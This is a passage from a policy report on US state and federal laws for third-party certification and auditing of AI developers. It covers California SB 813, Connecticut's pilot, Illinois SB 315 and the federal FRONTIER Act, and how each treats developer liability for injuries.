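Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman also weakened this case when he told Axios in October 2025 that certifiers for AI safety would emerge whatever state legislatures did, but would work much better if lawmakers set specific targets. If he is right, the state's main contribution is to choose the targets and hold certifiers to them, and it can do both without limiting anyone's right to sue. Supporters could answer that careless developers may not hire certifiers even if they are available.

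The industry's reaction to SB 813 complicates both sides' arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed the bill in April 2025, when it still offered near-total immunity. TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies and worried that industry would have too little say. In January 2026, after the liability clause had been removed, TechNet complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives," according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

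Trade groups represent many companies that would never need a certificate, so their opposition is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would have done. But it suggests that a legislature cannot count on immunity to win the industry's support.

### How SB 813 lost its liability clause

SB 813 originally included an affirmative defense for certified systems. In spring 2025, its author agreed to replace that defense with a presumption of due care. The presumption was still in the bill when the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on May 23 (Plural Policy, 2025). In October, Freedman told Axios that a refined version would offer a different type of legal protection.

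The version of January 5, 2026, offered none. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) shows that the changes were the author's own amendments. The Senate's floor analysis that month gave no reason for the removal, and neither the author nor Fathom appears to have explained it publicly. (The analysis also repeated an old cost estimate that described the presumption as if it were still there, which could easily mislead anyone researching the bill.)

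The presumption may have been dropped because the bill had stalled with it included, and because consumer groups and trial lawyers had objected to any special protection. Another plausible reason is that the presumption gave developers so little that they lost almost nothing without it.

The Senate passed the bill in late January. In June its author rewrote it again so that a state commission would publish two levels of standards, one for systems that met California law and one for systems that went substantially beyond it. The reward for certification was now a better reputation. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the higher level because it would give careful developers a credible way to show what they had done.

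At a hearing on July 1, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the rule that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Its staff listed the rule among several changes that responded to feedback but did not say who had asked for it.

The Consumer Attorneys and the coalition of consumer and children's advocates were listed as opponents of the bill in January but not in July, when the remaining opponents were business groups. This fits the idea that these groups had objected mainly to the liability protection, although they may have dropped their opposition for other reasons.

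The legislature later dropped the commission and the two levels of standards. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0 on August 30, and the governor signed it on September 9 as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026.

### What California's law offers instead

The chaptered text, which GovBuddy reproduces, contains no defense, presumption, immunity or cap on damages. It does not require developers to hire a certifier. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for choosing certifiers, and it must publish a statement that the state does not endorse any AI system.

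The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its evidence rule may not apply to any audits until some time after that. The rule covers audits that follow a standard identified under the law, so the state must first identify one.

The law also defines an audit narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. This is different from testing whether the company's product is safe. An audit of the medical chatbot might show that the developer kept proper records and had the required procedures, but the widow's lawyer could fairly respond that nobody had checked what the chatbot told people about their medicine.

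Certifiers may charge developers market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, although a certifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

### Virginia and Connecticut

Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia's governor had signed SB 384 and HB 797, which direct a legislative commission to evaluate whether to develop a framework for certifiers. Virginia therefore has neither certificates nor liability protection tied to them yet.

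Connecticut went further in House Bill 5222, which its legislature passed in May 2026. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five certifiers for a pilot program, according to the legislature's research office, OLR (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Fathom reports that verified companies gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. The phrase suggests that a company could use its verification as evidence, which would be closer to California's audit rule than to Ohio's near-immunity. How much this evidence would help a defendant depends on the clause's wording.

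A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Its report could provide some of the first real evidence on whether developers want certificates. But if every verified company receives the same legal benefit, the evaluators can't tell from the number that join how many would have joined without it. They could ask companies why they applied, but a better test would be to offer the benefit for some types of product and not others.

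### Customers, governments and insurers

The model of three levels of care gives an idea of how large a substitute reward would have to be. In it, certified care costs $2 million and reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. A developer that expects to pay a fifth of the harm faces a total cost of $2 million with no care and $2.8 million with certified care. Full protection closes this gap by removing the $800,000 of expected liability.

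An extra $800,000 of profit from customers who prefer certified systems would close the gap just as well. Injured people would keep their claims, and developers that expected to pay for most of the harm would still have a reason to exceed the certifier's standard.

One contract with a hospital chain that cares about certification could be worth more than that. CIO Dive notes that companies can already look for independent testing of AI. The earliest certificates would probably go to suppliers of banks, hospitals and schools, which have their own legal duties and staff who compare suppliers. Users of free chatbots are less likely to check for a certificate.

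In its January argument for SB 813, Fathom compared certifiers to three existing systems. Of the three, the LEED rating for green buildings is the closest to a certificate with no legal protection. Owners pay for it because it attracts tenants, and some governments require it for their own buildings. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes rules that public companies must follow, so it is a better precedent for compulsory standards. NIST's cybersecurity framework is voluntary for most private companies, but Ohio gives companies that follow it a legal defense.

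Government purchasing could also reward certification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government procurement officers might be reward enough. Under the January 2026 version of SB 813, a commission would have used standards developed through certifiers to advise state agencies that buy AI. The enacted law does not include that advisory role.

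A California bill that took this approach, SB 892 of 2024, would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state adopted a purchasing standard. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he expected delays and higher costs for important projects. A state could avoid that problem by giving certified suppliers extra points when it compares bids, so agencies could keep buying in the meantime.

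Insurance discounts are less of an independent reward than they seem. Suppose an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay, and the developer would have to pay for 40 percent of the harm. The developer's premium would be $4 million with no care and $1.6 million with certified care. The $2.4 million discount exceeds the $2 million cost of care, but the developer would save the same amount in expected damages if it had no insurance.

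A discount does help when a developer underestimates its own risks. The developer in the earlier example, which believed every risk was half its true size, took no care unless it expected to pay for more than two thirds of the harm. With a premium based on the true risks, certified care would be worthwhile once the developer expected to pay for more than one third. The insurer would need reliable claims data to set that premium, and AI cases have not yet produced much.

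A legislature that hopes insurers will reward certification should not also give certified developers full immunity, which would leave them no premium to reduce.

### Making audits compulsory

The coalition of consumer and children's advocates thought the simplest answer was to regulate AI developers like makers of other dangerous products. If the law requires an audit, the state need not offer developers anything in exchange.

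Illinois chose certification without liability protection in SB 315, which applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to the materials it needs and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any departures from the requirements, and the quality of its internal controls. State officials can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

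California's legislature has considered compulsory audits several times without enacting them, including in earlier versions of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, and SB 243, its chatbot law. Business groups opposing another bill argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common procedures or rules of conduct. That is a good reason to build up the profession before requiring companies to use it. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the profession some time to develop, and California's new law could produce qualified auditors.

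Compulsory audits also have a narrower purpose than the certificates in the safe harbor bills. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan for catastrophic risks and complies with the rest of the law. The audit would probably not examine ordinary medical advice, and a small company that built a therapy app on someone else's model would not need one. For most of the injuries in this report, lawsuits would still be the main pressure on the developer.

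### What the companies have supported

In 2024, Anthropic argued that industry, government and academia should develop outside testing gradually, because nobody yet knew which standards would be right. In June 2026, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the largest models by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make those dangers worse. Amodei drew a comparison with aviation, and his proposal would let the government block the release of an unsafe model.

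Anthropic also proposed that government or a pooled fund could pay evaluators, so that they would not depend on any one developer for income. This would be a more direct way to deal with the certifier's need to please clients than a ban on fees tied to results.

The companies disagreed more sharply over SB 3444, the Illinois disclosure bill. Anthropic opposed it, while OpenAI supported it but later disavowed its liability protection. Liability was unsettled in the Illinois Senate. On February 18, 2026, the same committee received both SB 3444 and the proposed AI Product Liability Act, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media* (2026).

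The Assembly committee's staff reported that both companies publicly supported SB 315. This is the best evidence that large developers will accept outside inspection without immunity. It is limited because a company may support a bill it expects to pass anyway, and a compulsory rule also binds its competitors. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones. A developer that supports mandatory audits might still refuse to volunteer for one if no other developer did.

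### Federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require every large frontier developer to hire federally licensed certifiers, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), and it would preserve common-law remedies for injured people. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that the audits would take place twice a year and that the draft's liability shield would protect the certifiers.

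The draft bill would impose a civil penalty of $1 million per violation on developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, each penalty would equal 0.02 percent of revenue. The draft also allows court orders, which might worry such a company more.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, turns one part of the draft into a bill. The House bill sets two levels of inspection. Large frontier developers need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also need a licensed certifier to judge whether their frameworks and practices are adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

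A certifier can lose its license if the models it assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it can show that it found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives certifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find, and their reports could help injured people if courts let them see the reports.

According to BillTrack50's summary, the act would override state laws that impose new audit duties on developers, but preserve state powers over consumer protection and the safety of minors. It might therefore override Illinois's audit requirement. Fathom welcomed the bill and, at least in its public statement, did not ask for liability protection for developers. It did want the government to be able to push companies to fix problems earlier.

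| Law or bill | Must developers be inspected? | Effect on developers' liability for injuries | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | No protection; an audit is relevant evidence | Enacted September 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | No; the law orders a study | None | Signed by April 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No; it creates a pilot program | "Evidentiary support" for verified companies | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
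| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for the largest developers | No reported protection | Signed July 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, for large developers | Ordinary injury suits continue; certifiers get strong protection | In House committees in September 2026 |

Two other federal bills, the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act, would change developers' liability directly, but in opposite directions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in September. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will expire.

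Proposals for a federal shield are likely to return. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, Dean Ball described a federal liability standard that protects developers from most claims as the industry's "lowest-hanging fruit." He thought OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and even Meta could agree on a common position. Because a nationwide shield would be worth much more to developers than a single state's, Congress could demand much stricter inspection in return.
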